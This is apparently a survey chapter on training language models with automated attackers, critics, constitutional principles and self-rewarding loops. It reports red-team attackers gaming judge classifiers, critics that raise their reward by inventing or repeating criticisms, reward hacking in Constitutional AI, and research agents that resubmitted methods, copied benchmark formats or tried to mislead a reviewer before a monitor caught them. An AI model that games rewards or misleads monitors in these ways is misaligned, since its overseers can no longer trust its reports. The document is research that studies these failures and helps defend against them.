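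The measure approximates regret, the difference between the learner's reward and the reward of the best possible model. Using regret makes the creator less likely to write impossible prompts, which have no regret because the best possible model would do no better on them than the learner. An attacker rewarded for every failure would be rewarded for such prompts. Since nobody has the best possible model, the learner's best sampled answer stands in for that model's answer. A prompt on which all the sampled answers are equally bad therefore looks uninformative, even if a better model could answer it.

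Ye and colleagues tested *eva* on Gemma-2-9B, starting from 10,000 mostly human-written prompts. One round of DPO on these prompts gave a win rate of 51.6% on Arena-Hard. A second round raised it to 60.1% with prompts generated by *eva*, and to 59.8% with new, mostly human prompts, so the generated prompts were at least as useful. With an online reinforcement-learning method, *eva* raised the win rate from 52.6% to 62.4%, about the same as ordinary training with six times as many human prompts.

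How much of this comes from choosing the right prompts is less clear. The table compares ways of choosing them in the DPO experiment.

| How the creator chose prompts to vary | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---:|
| No further round | 51.6% |
| At random | 57.5% |
| Highest variance in reward | 54.8% |
| Smallest gap between best and worst reward | 52.3% |
| Largest gap between best and worst reward | 60.1% |

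Choosing prompts at random was enough to gain 5.9 of the 8.5 percentage points. The other 2.6 are less certain because Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts. Selecting them by variance did worse than random choice, which is surprising because variance and the gap between best and worst would usually rank prompts in a similar order. Writing new prompts clearly mattered, since training on the informative prompts without varying them reached only 55.3% to 56.1%.

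The gains also depended on the test. On AlpacaEval, a broader test of instruction following, the DPO version's score rose only from 55.01% to 55.35%, while the online version's rose by almost 7 points. Over three rounds, the prompts became more complex and shifted towards mathematics and programming. A team that wants better summaries would have to check that its seeds don't shift the same way.

### Attackers that cheat

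For an attacker, writing a garbled query is often easier than finding a real fault. When Hong and colleagues attacked instruction-following models, they added a penalty from a classifier that detects gibberish, which made most of the queries readable. The attacker still sometimes gave unfinished sentences to one target, Dolly, which tended to continue a text instead of following its instructions. This is a real weakness, but learning to handle unfinished sentences may do little for Dolly's users.

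Unanswerable queries are harder to filter. An attacker could ask how many kilograms patients lost on dulaglutide when the abstract gives no such figure. This question is fair only if the judge rewards the learner for saying that the abstract doesn't give the figure. The check on each query therefore has to use the same standard for a good answer as the judge.

Attackers can also add meaningless text to make a query look new. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker did this, so they added the length term to discourage it. They also reasoned that ordinary users are more likely to come across short, simple attacks by accident.

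Drift away from the seed was harder to prevent. For unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged two measures of success, a general moderation score and the yes-or-no question for the specific goal. The attacker trained for general success never achieved the specific goal, and the curiosity attacker achieved it 1% of the time. Their own attackers achieved it only 15% of the time with one attempt and 3% with several, because they mostly optimized the moderation score and ignored the goal. The averaging probably contributed, since an attack that gets a full moderation score but misses its goal still earns half of the success reward. In the prompt-injection experiments, the goal was the only measure of success, and this problem did not occur.

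An attacker can also be rewarded when the learner behaves well but the judge misclassifies its reply. Hong and colleagues report that their attacker found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2, a model trained to avoid them. The examples they print look more like mistakes by the classifier. In one, Llama 2 politely explained that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gave the reply a 94% probability of being toxic. Llama 2 had been instructed to explain why a question made no sense, and several of the replies do so, if clumsily. The 196 prompts are therefore weak evidence that the attacker found toxic behaviour that human testers had missed.

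The incentive for this kind of cheating grows as the learner improves. If an attacker were rewarded every time the imperfect judge from the previous section flagged an answer, 73% of its rewards would come from good answers once only 2% of answers were bad. Training would then steer the attacker towards queries that lead the judge to flag good answers.

Perez and colleagues recommend having other classifiers or people confirm what a flawed classifier flags. The Capital One researchers used a second classifier to check some of their results. Beutel and colleagues saw anecdotal signs that narrow grading questions make the judge harder to fool, but they describe the problem as open. A loop can also withhold the attacker's reward until a second judge agrees.

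## Training a critic whose criticisms are true and useful

A good criticism identifies a real fault and helps the learner write a better answer, but a criticism can do one without the other. In the dulaglutide summary, the learner claimed that the drug helps young people lose weight, although the abstract reports no effect on BMI. If the critic correctly objects that the summary leaves out the placebo, the learner may add the placebo and leave the false claim in place. If the critic instead objects that the patients gained weight, which is false, the learner will probably delete the claim about weight loss, making the summary accurate.

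A model asked for criticism can nearly always produce some, so critics tend to invent faults and list trivial ones. An invented fault can lead the learner to make a correct answer wrong, and a long list of trivial faults can make a serious one easy to miss.

### Learning to criticise from people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries by imitating human criticism. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Labellers criticised a model's summaries, and supervised fine-tuning taught the next model to reproduce their criticisms. In one example, the model gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom was in a video game. Labellers later judged whether the model's criticisms were valid and helpful, and the model learned to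 predict those judgements too.

The main experiment tested whether these criticisms helped people find faults in summaries. Labellers listed every fault they could find in a summary, and half of them also saw up to eight criticisms from the model. Some summaries came from the model, some from people working honestly, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers who saw the criticisms found about 50% more faults. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labellers who didn't see them.

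Labellers might have accepted bad suggestions from the model, so Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the results. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The writers accepted 71% of the criticisms from labellers with help as valid, and 73% of those from labellers without it. The average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, so help produced more criticisms at almost the same accuracy. But the largest increase was in criticisms of minor faults, and labellers still found the model's criticisms much less helpful than human ones.

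The criticisms were less clearly useful for revision. Larger models improved their summaries more with a criticism than without one, but only if they first wrote several criticisms and kept the one with the highest predicted helpfulness. Small models did not improve. Writing eight revisions without criticism and keeping the best one may have worked even better.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain every flaw it can detect. They had the model write two answers to the same question and compared three averages:

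G = quality of a single answer

D = quality of the answer that the model considers less likely to be flawed

C = quality of the answer whose criticism people consider less severe

D − G measures how much the model gains from detecting flaws, much like the generation–verification gap. D − C measures how much better the model is at detecting flaws than at explaining them. D − C was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, and negative for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, it did not shrink as models got larger.

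This suggests that models have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their criticisms. But part of the gap may arise because a model recognises a labeller's writing style and has learned that this labeller's summaries often contain mistakes, without identifying any particular mistake. A critic trained by imitation is also unlikely to produce a criticism that no labeller would have written.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

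In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to critique code instead of summaries, using RLHF instead of imitation. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

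The contractors then compared their own description of the bug with three criticisms written by models. They rated whether each criticism caught the bug, covered the serious problems, and contained invented bugs or quibbles. A reward model learned to predict their overall rating, and the critic learned through PPO to raise that predicted rating.

Inserting bugs made the ratings more reliable because contractors knew what a good criticism had to mention. They agreed with each other less often about criticisms of unmodified code. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, though GPT-4 rather than human raters judged this.

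CriticGPT and suitably prompted ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to shorter human reviews, and then to reviewers' unfamiliarity with particular software libraries. They expect some people could outperform the models.

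CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. This comparison overstates how much the critic helps people, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

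A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also makes more false claims. Recall is the share of real bugs it catches, and precision is the share of its claims that are correct. Suppose a program has two bugs. A critic that makes two claims, one of them correct, has 50% recall and 50% precision. A critic that makes eight claims and catches both bugs has 100% recall but only 25% precision. A person can dismiss the six false claims, but a learner that acts on all eight may break working code.

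McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. A search procedure produced 28 candidate criticisms and chose the one that maximised

score = r + α · k

where r is the reward model's score, k is the number of passages that the criticism quotes from the answer, and α sets how much length counts. A larger α favours longer criticisms. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but still far more than people did. Contractors who edited its criticisms caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

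Both OpenAI projects used critics to help human raters. More recent systems train critics with rewards that a program or another model calculates for each criticism, so they can use large-scale reinforcement learning without a person reading every criticism.

### Four rewards for a critic

The simplest reward uses answers with a known verdict. If v is the correct verdict and v̂ is the critic's,

r_verdict = 1 if v̂ = v, otherwise 0

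This reward does not depend on the critic's reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied critics that compare two answers and say which is better. Such a critic can be right half the time by guessing. Flawed criticisms accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for this task. In mathematics, by contrast, models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

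A simple model shows how such figures could arise. Suppose a critic finds the deciding fault with probability q and otherwise guesses, with an even chance of being right. It then gives the right verdict (1 + q)/2 of the time, and a share (1 − q)/(1 + q) of its right verdicts are lucky guesses. If q is 0.6, the critic misses the deciding fault in 40% of cases but is still right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts are lucky guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar accuracy, 82%, on the same dataset.

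Another reward depends on whether the criticism leads to a better answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea for programming in a method called CTRL:

r_revision = 1 if the revised program passes all the tests, otherwise 0

The critic learned in two stages. In the first, a model that could see the test results wrote criticisms, and supervised fine-tuning taught the critic to write similar ones without seeing the results. In the second, the critic wrote several criticisms of each program, a frozen model used each one to revise the program, and GRPO rewarded the criticisms whose revisions passed the tests. Training used 18,820 problems. PPO was unstable because its value function could not reliably estimate the quality of a criticism.

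The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote and revised the programs. Every figure is a percentage of all problems.

| Critic | Solved after one revision | Wrong programs made right | Right programs made wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| The same Qwen model, untrained as a critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
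| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL, supervised stage only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL, both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The critic's advantage over GPT-4o comes mostly from breaking fewer correct programs. After the supervised stage, following the critic's advice broke about 38% of the programs that were already correct, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 11%. Five rounds of criticism and revision raised the share of solved problems to 16.24%.

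The improvement was smaller on easier problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o solved 33.39% with the trained critic and 35.36% with the untrained Qwen model as critic.

A critic can earn the revision reward with a false criticism that happens to prompt a good rewrite. Xie and colleagues found that programs changed more when revised with their trained critic's feedback than after self-criticism. They take this as a sign that the critic recommends larger structural changes, but some of the gain could also come from starting again. The critic remained poor at recognising programs that fail, with an F1 score of 45%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high.

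*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two rewards to train a critic that helps another model detect sarcasm in captioned images. The critic gives each draft a score s of 0, 1 or 2, and earns s − 1 if the draft's verdict is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. It also earns +1 if its feedback turns a wrong verdict into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Needless advice about a good answer therefore earns nothing for its effect on the revision, whereas CTRL gives it full reward as long as the program still passes. But when there are only two verdicts, any criticism that persuades the model to change a wrong verdict corrects it, whatever reason the criticism gives.

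Comparing the critic's reasons with a person's addresses this weakness more directly. Wang and colleagues have another model extract the main points from both criticisms and calculate the F1 score of their overlap. The critic's reward is

r = −1 if the format is invalid

r = 0 if the verdict is wrong

r = 1 + λ · h if the verdict is right

where h is 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Human criticisms covered about 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples. A separate reward model learned from these to predict the bonus for the rest.

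Early versions rewarded the critic for recall instead of F1, and it learned to produce more and more criticisms until some matched the human ones. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. F1 discourages this because unmatched criticisms lower precision. In longer runs, the critic also raised its reward by repeating the same criticism many times. Wang and colleagues then instructed the model that measures overlap to check for repetition first.

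The similarity reward improved the 7-billion-parameter critic on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8%, but the seven printed scores average 63.4%. A critic trained on verdicts alone averaged 61.6%, so the gain is about 2 percentage points, not 3. The criticisms also seem to have become more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only the critic's comments, accuracy on a programming benchmark was 87.2%, compared with 82.3% using comments from the critic trained on verdicts alone. The method still depends on human criticisms, and the critic gets no bonus for a valid point that the human writer missed.

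A second model can instead check whether each criticised fault is real. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applies this kind of check to mathematics. In its simplest form, the reward is

r = r_verdict · m

where m is 1 if the checker confirms the faults and 0 if it does not. A critic that invents a reason then earns nothing for the right verdict. In principle the checker's task is easier than the critic's, because it only has to examine a fault that the critic has already located.

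An untrained checker can be very unreliable. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 criticisms by hand and asked three models which ones were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. GPT-4o mini's score is well below chance, which suggests that it gave mostly the same answer. When the models had a human criticism to compare against, agreement rose to 92%, 86% and 73%, respectively. The checker therefore probably needs either training on criticisms that people have marked as sound or unsound, or a reference such as the abstract.

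### A right verdict for an invented reason

Suppose the critic writes four criticisms of the dulaglutide summary, all with the correct verdict that the summary is unfaithful:

- A: The abstract reports no effect on BMI, so the claim about weight loss is wrong.
- B: The abstract reports that patients gained weight, so the claim about weight loss is wrong.
- C: The summary does not mention the placebo.
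- D: The drug controlled blood sugar no better than the placebo, so the claim that it works is wrong.

Criticisms B and D are invented, and C is true but minor. We assume that the learner changes only what the criticism mentions, that a person has written a criticism like A for comparison, and that λ is 1.

| Criticism | Verdict only | Revision | Similarity to a human criticism | Verdict and checked fault |
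|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: true and useful | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B: invented but useful | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| C: true but minor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: invented and harmful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The verdict reward gives all four the same score, so in GRPO every advantage is zero and training doesn't discourage the invented reasons. The revision reward penalises D because the learner deletes the true statement that the drug works and keeps the false one about weight. It wouldn't penalise D if the learner reread the abstract and corrected the weight claim by itself.

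The similarity reward gives D less than A, but this matters only if the group contains a criticism like A. If all the sampled criticisms give invented reasons, they all get a reward of 1 and again have zero advantage. B might even get the full bonus if the model that measures overlap detects only that both criticisms reject the claim about weight loss.

The check for real faults rejects B and D but accepts C. Multiplying its score by the revision reward leaves only A with a reward of 1. In GRPO, this gives A an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Combining the two requires an extra revision and an extra check for every criticism, and it still needs a reliable way to judge the revised summary.

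### Choosing and calibrating a critic

The learner can act as its own critic, but Tayal and colleagues cite evidence that a separately trained critic improves reasoning more. CTRL is a reasonable compromise because it starts the critic and the program writer from the same model and trains only the critic further. A separate critic can also advise a model whose weights are unavailable. The trained Qwen critic raised GPT-4o's results on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%, so a critic does not have to be stronger than the model it advises.

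Small critics are riskier than large ones. Before training any critics, Xie and colleagues paired Qwen models of three sizes and gave the critics test results. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, a 7-billion-parameter critic brought no improvement, while a 32-billion-parameter critic raised the number of solved problems by 50%. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, a critic of the same size reduced its results by a third. The largest critic also slightly reduced the smallest writer's results, so a larger critic did not always help. So few programs passed at the start that each of these percentages probably reflects a handful of problems. A critic about as large as the learner is a sensible starting point, and a smaller one is worth using only if tests show that it repairs more answers than it damages.

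A critic writing free text can name a fault that nobody foresaw, but it is more likely to overlook a known requirement than one following a rubric. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to get both advantages by writing a new rubric for each answer. One model lists what to assess and describes what the scores from 0 to 5 mean. Another takes one item at a time and produces a score, a reason, a specific suggestion and a revised answer. On 240 answers, human raters gave these rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, against 3.33 for a fixed checklist of similar length. The gap in coverage was smaller, at 4.24 against 4.03.

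The evidence that such rubrics improve answers is weaker. Du and colleagues report that 73% of revisions were better than the originals and 93% were at least as good. But GPT-5 wrote the examples that trained the critic and also graded the revisions, using the same rubric item that had guided them, so the critic may partly have learned what GPT-5 rates highly. For the dulaglutide summary, a practical format would be a short rubric on claims, doses and duration, with one free-text item for anything else and a quotation as evidence of each fault.

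People still need to check some criticisms to measure how often the critic is wrong, but a few hundred checks are enough. If the critic invents about 20% of its criticisms, checking 60 estimates that rate to within about 10 percentage points, and checking 250 estimates it to within 5. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a critic that invents 20% and one that invents 10% requires checking about 200 criticisms from each. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 criticisms, which is too few for a precise estimate. The model they chose to measure similarity agreed with 42 of those labels, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 94%.

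A team should check good and bad answers separately, since a critic can describe real faults well and still invent many in good answers. With 250 of each, the team can measure how often the critic invents a fault in a good answer and how often it misses the fault that matters in a bad one. Human judgements of criticisms are noisy. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, labellers comparing two criticisms agreed only about 75% of the time. Inserting known faults, as the CriticGPT contractors did, makes the bad answers easier to check. But McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ from the errors models make naturally, so some bad answers should be the learner's own failures.

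## Turning critiques into training for the learner

Before a critique can change the learner's weights, the trainer has to convert it into data that a training algorithm can use, and this conversion usually loses some of the critique's content.

In the dulaglutide example, suppose the learner responds to the criticism of its weight-loss claim with this revision: "Over 26 weeks, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. It had no effect on BMI." The table shows how a trainer could use this exchange to train the learner.

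| Route | What the learner trains on | What survives of the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Revise once | Nothing; the user gets the revision | All of it, until the conversation ends |
| Imitation | The request, followed by the revision | The changes it led to |
| Preference pair | The request, with the revision marked as better than the draft | The contrast between the two texts |
| Numerical reward | The request and the draft, with a reward of 0 | One number |
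| Critique in context | A new answer and its reward, with the request, draft and critique as input | All of it, as input |

Imitation makes the whole revision more probable, including any mistake that a false critique introduced. With a preference pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β · (d_revision − d_draft))

where d is the log-probability of a text under the learner minus its log-probability under the frozen starting copy, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), and β sets how closely the learner stays to that copy. Only the difference counts, so training can reduce the loss by making the draft much less probable without making the revision any more probable. The pair also doesn't mark which change mattered. This revision drops the claim about weight, but it also adds the duration and a second sentence. If most revisions are longer than their drafts, the learner may simply learn to write more.

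### Revising without training

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses critiques to improve a single answer and then discards them. One model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, with a separate prompt for each step. The prompts include example comments that identify the faulty phrase and suggest a change. The cycle repeats up to four times, and the model is given its earlier drafts and comments to make repeated mistakes less likely.

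With GPT-4, the method raised the share of programs that the model made faster from 27.3% to 36.0%. On a task that required a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the score rose from 15% to 45%. In dialogue comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the revised reply 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues report this 49.2-point difference as a gain, but it measures how much more often one reply was preferred and shouldn't be averaged with gains in accuracy. Their headline figure of about 20% seems to include it in such an average.

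The content of the comments mattered more on some tasks than others. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. On code optimisation, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. The first draft scored 23.9, so even revising with specific comments gained only 3.6 points.

None of the three models gained more than 0.2 points in mathematics. ChatGPT commented that everything looked good on 94% of the problems. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, so the models could fix some errors that they couldn't find.

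### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. They first trained it to imitate revised answers, then used reinforcement learning on preferences that a model supplied.

The red-team prompts came from people and from a model. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them in earlier projects, in which they tried to bait a model into harmful replies. A pre-trained model generated another 140,335 from examples. The supervised phase handled each prompt as follows:

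1. A model trained only to be helpful answers the prompt, often harmfully.
2. A program draws one of 16 written principles at random. Each principle consists of an instruction for criticising the answer and an instruction for rewriting it.
3. The model criticises its answer, for instance by identifying what is dangerous or illegal in it.
4. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harmful content.
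5. The program draws another principle and repeats the process on the revision, until there are four revisions.

This makes nine generated texts per prompt, or about 1.6 million in total. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions from all four rounds, but not on the critiques. To keep it useful, they also trained it on two of the helpful model's answers to each of 135,296 human-written requests for help.

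Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer directly. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Most of the improvement came with the first revision. The harmlessness score kept rising with later revisions, while the score that measured only helpfulness fell.

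For the reinforcement-learning phase, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each red-team prompt. A feedback model then chose the less harmful answer according to a principle drawn from another set of 16. Its probabilities served as the label, so a 70% preference was recorded as 0.7 rather than 1. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF, with nearly a million additional model-generated prompts.

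Having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing made its choices more accurate, but the model gave nearly every choice a probability close to 0 or 1, and the learner's answers became more extreme. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the reward-model formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a score lead of 4.6, and a 60% preference to a lead of 0.4. The restriction therefore greatly reduces what the learner can gain by exaggerating.

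Crowdworkers who compared the models in open-ended conversations rated those from the reinforcement-learning phase as significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback, and not much less helpful. The model trained only to imitate revisions was less harmful than the model trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than the model trained on human labels of both helpfulness and harm. Much of the gain in harmlessness therefore came from reinforcement learning.

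But the comparison with human labels is not entirely fair. In the final test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless evasive one. The human harm labels were collected earlier, without that instruction, and probably favoured evasive answers. Some of Constitutional AI's advantage may therefore come from better instructions, which Anthropic could also have given to human labellers.

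Training for too long produced reward hacking. The model became too harsh, or added stock reassurances to most of its replies to red-team prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, although they did not measure the effect.

People still labelled all the helpfulness comparisons, including those used to train the model that wrote the critiques. They also wrote the principles, the worked examples and about a quarter of the red-team prompts. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as ad hoc and recommend that a wider group of people revise them.

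In Constitutional AI, the principles are instructions to a critic or judge. By 2026 Anthropic was also experimenting with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a base model on documents written by language models and then on a small set of chat transcripts. The technology vendor Apolo describes these documents as articles, papers and stories about an AI that follows its constitution. In that case the learner trains directly on text about the principles, without a draft or a critique. Apolo's account is second-hand and doesn't show how much of Claude's production training works this way.

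### Learners that score their own answers

The reward model in Constitutional AI stays fixed while the learner trains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead have the learner score its own answers, so that its judgement might improve along with its writing. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading.

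In each later round, a fixed Llama 2 chat model wrote new prompts, and the learner answered each one four times. The learner then graded every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, briefly justifying each grade. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair for DPO. These justifications served as critiques, but only the grades affected training. GPT-4 judged the results in the table.

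| Model | Training | Wins and losses against the previous model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| M1 | Human-written answers and grading examples | – | 9.94% |
| M2 | 3,964 pairs graded by M1 | 55.5% and 11.7% | 15.38% |
| M3 | 6,942 pairs graded by M2 | 47.7% and 12.5% | 20.44% |

The gains were still substantial in the last round. Yuan and colleagues expect them to level off, but three models are too few to show when. The models did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and the researchers take this as a sign that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics. Its method has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

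The procedure relied more on outside judgment than its name implies. Human rankings determined which grading examples entered the seed data. During training, Claude 2 compared saved versions of the learner every 200 steps, and the researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop. This outside check may have prevented some of the damage that longer training on the learner's own grades would have caused.

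*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) identifies another weakness of self-rewarding, which does not train the judge directly. In its method, the model also compares its own judgements, and the better and worse ones form preference pairs. This improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three benchmarks without additional human feedback, and the model's judgements correlated better with those of people and of GPT-4. The method also needed length control, because answers tend to keep getting longer when a model supplies the feedback. A small preference for longer answers is enough to cause this if the model repeatedly trains on the answers it grades highest.

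### Keeping more of the critique

Reducing a critique to a grade of 2 out of 5 loses the information that the claim about weight is wrong. Reinforcement learning can preserve this information by putting the critique in the learner's input. The learner reads the request, the draft and the critique, writes several new answers, and receives a reward for each one.

Giving the learner a critique is particularly useful for hard queries, because it can help the learner produce some good answers where it would otherwise produce only bad ones, and GRPO needs both. But users don't supply critiques with their requests, and training with the critique in the input mainly teaches the learner to revise. To improve first drafts, the trainer can remove the critique from the input and train the learner to imitate the successful answers.

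According to Tayal and colleagues, early methods removed the critique from the model's input, while later ones such as ALT kept it so that the model would learn how a critique leads to a correction. They warn that a model trained this way may follow every critique, including false ones. A trainer could guard against this by mixing false critiques into the training data and rewarding the model for leaving correct answers unchanged.

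In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) keep only the location of the fault from the critique. The learner can use a command to delete its last X tokens and then continue writing. In the dulaglutide summary, it would delete "and helps them lose weight" and keep the rest. Sel and colleagues tested the method only on unsafe content.

Training begins with 300,000 examples. A program inserts an unsafe passage into a safe answer, so the correct deletion and the correct continuation are both known in advance. During reinforcement learning, a critic marks unsafe passages in the learner's own answers, and GRPO uses the following rewards:

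| What the learner does | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes an unsafe passage and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes an unsafe passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a safe passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves an unsafe passage in place | −1 |

On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations, the original Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models failed 24% to 28% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the deletion command only reduced this to between 22% and 25%. Training on the supervised examples alone reduced it to between 14% and 17%, and the full method reduced it to 1% or 2%. Against attacks that insert harmful material partway through an answer, training on the supervised examples reduced failures from at least 68% to between 3% and 6%, and adding reinforcement learning did not reduce them further.

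The method doesn't require an excellent critic. The stronger critic was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-made examples, but with one that was only 82% accurate, failures on LMSYS were still only 2% to 4%. Scores on four academic benchmarks barely changed. However, these benchmarks don't measure whether the learner refuses more harmless requests, and a bare refusal earns the full reward of +1 because it is safe. The learner also earns the same reward for writing something unsafe and then deleting it as for never writing it.

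### Agents that design the fix

A critique usually concerns one answer, but the same fault often appears in answers to many other requests. Recent systems give a language model the tools to identify the pattern, write training data to correct it and run the training.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent from the Anthropic Fellows Program that starts with a single example of bad behaviour. It proposes a hypothesis about which queries cause the behaviour, generates 20 harmful queries and 20 similar harmless ones, and measures how the learner responds. It uses the results to form further hypotheses and sets some aside for testing. A second agent then fine-tunes the learner, choosing the settings and the mixture of data over about 30 attempts.

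The agent made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with users who are wrong. The model's failure rate on an independent benchmark of sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%. The rate was only 5.3% on the test queries that the agent had generated. The tests differ, but the gap suggests that the agent's hypotheses missed many forms of sycophancy. The result was weaker on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The agent had to devote 85% of the training budget to ordinary data to keep the model from losing its general abilities.

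Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents more freedom. In this August 2026 study, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten failures, for up to 48 hours. They could change both the training method and the data, but each attempt had only about 30 minutes on one GPU. A monitor rejected any method that copied a stronger model or used test data. For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

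closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents maximised the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The dulaglutide error is what Chen and colleagues call hallucination, a claim that a given source does not support. The best method for hallucination closed 40% of the gap. In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

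The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to outperform the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since the researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

A monitor identified 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The agents did not try hard to avoid detection, so the low count is weak evidence about agents that do.

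A further test used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet wrote some 2,400 training examples. Training on them closed 65% of the gap on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered the same ten failures that Sonnet was working on, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's full alignment training.

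*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, November 2026) describes a smaller experiment. Skye and Eam gave GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safety of a Gemma 4 model that someone had modified to remove its refusals. The agent wrote 1,098 conversations for fine-tuning. In one of them, a user asks for a message telling a client that a repair is finished when it has not begun. The model declines, then helps when the user asks for an honest update instead, so the example teaches the learner both what to refuse and when to stop refusing.

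| Result on held-out questions | Official Gemma 4 | Modified version | After the agent's training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judgements of harmful help | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
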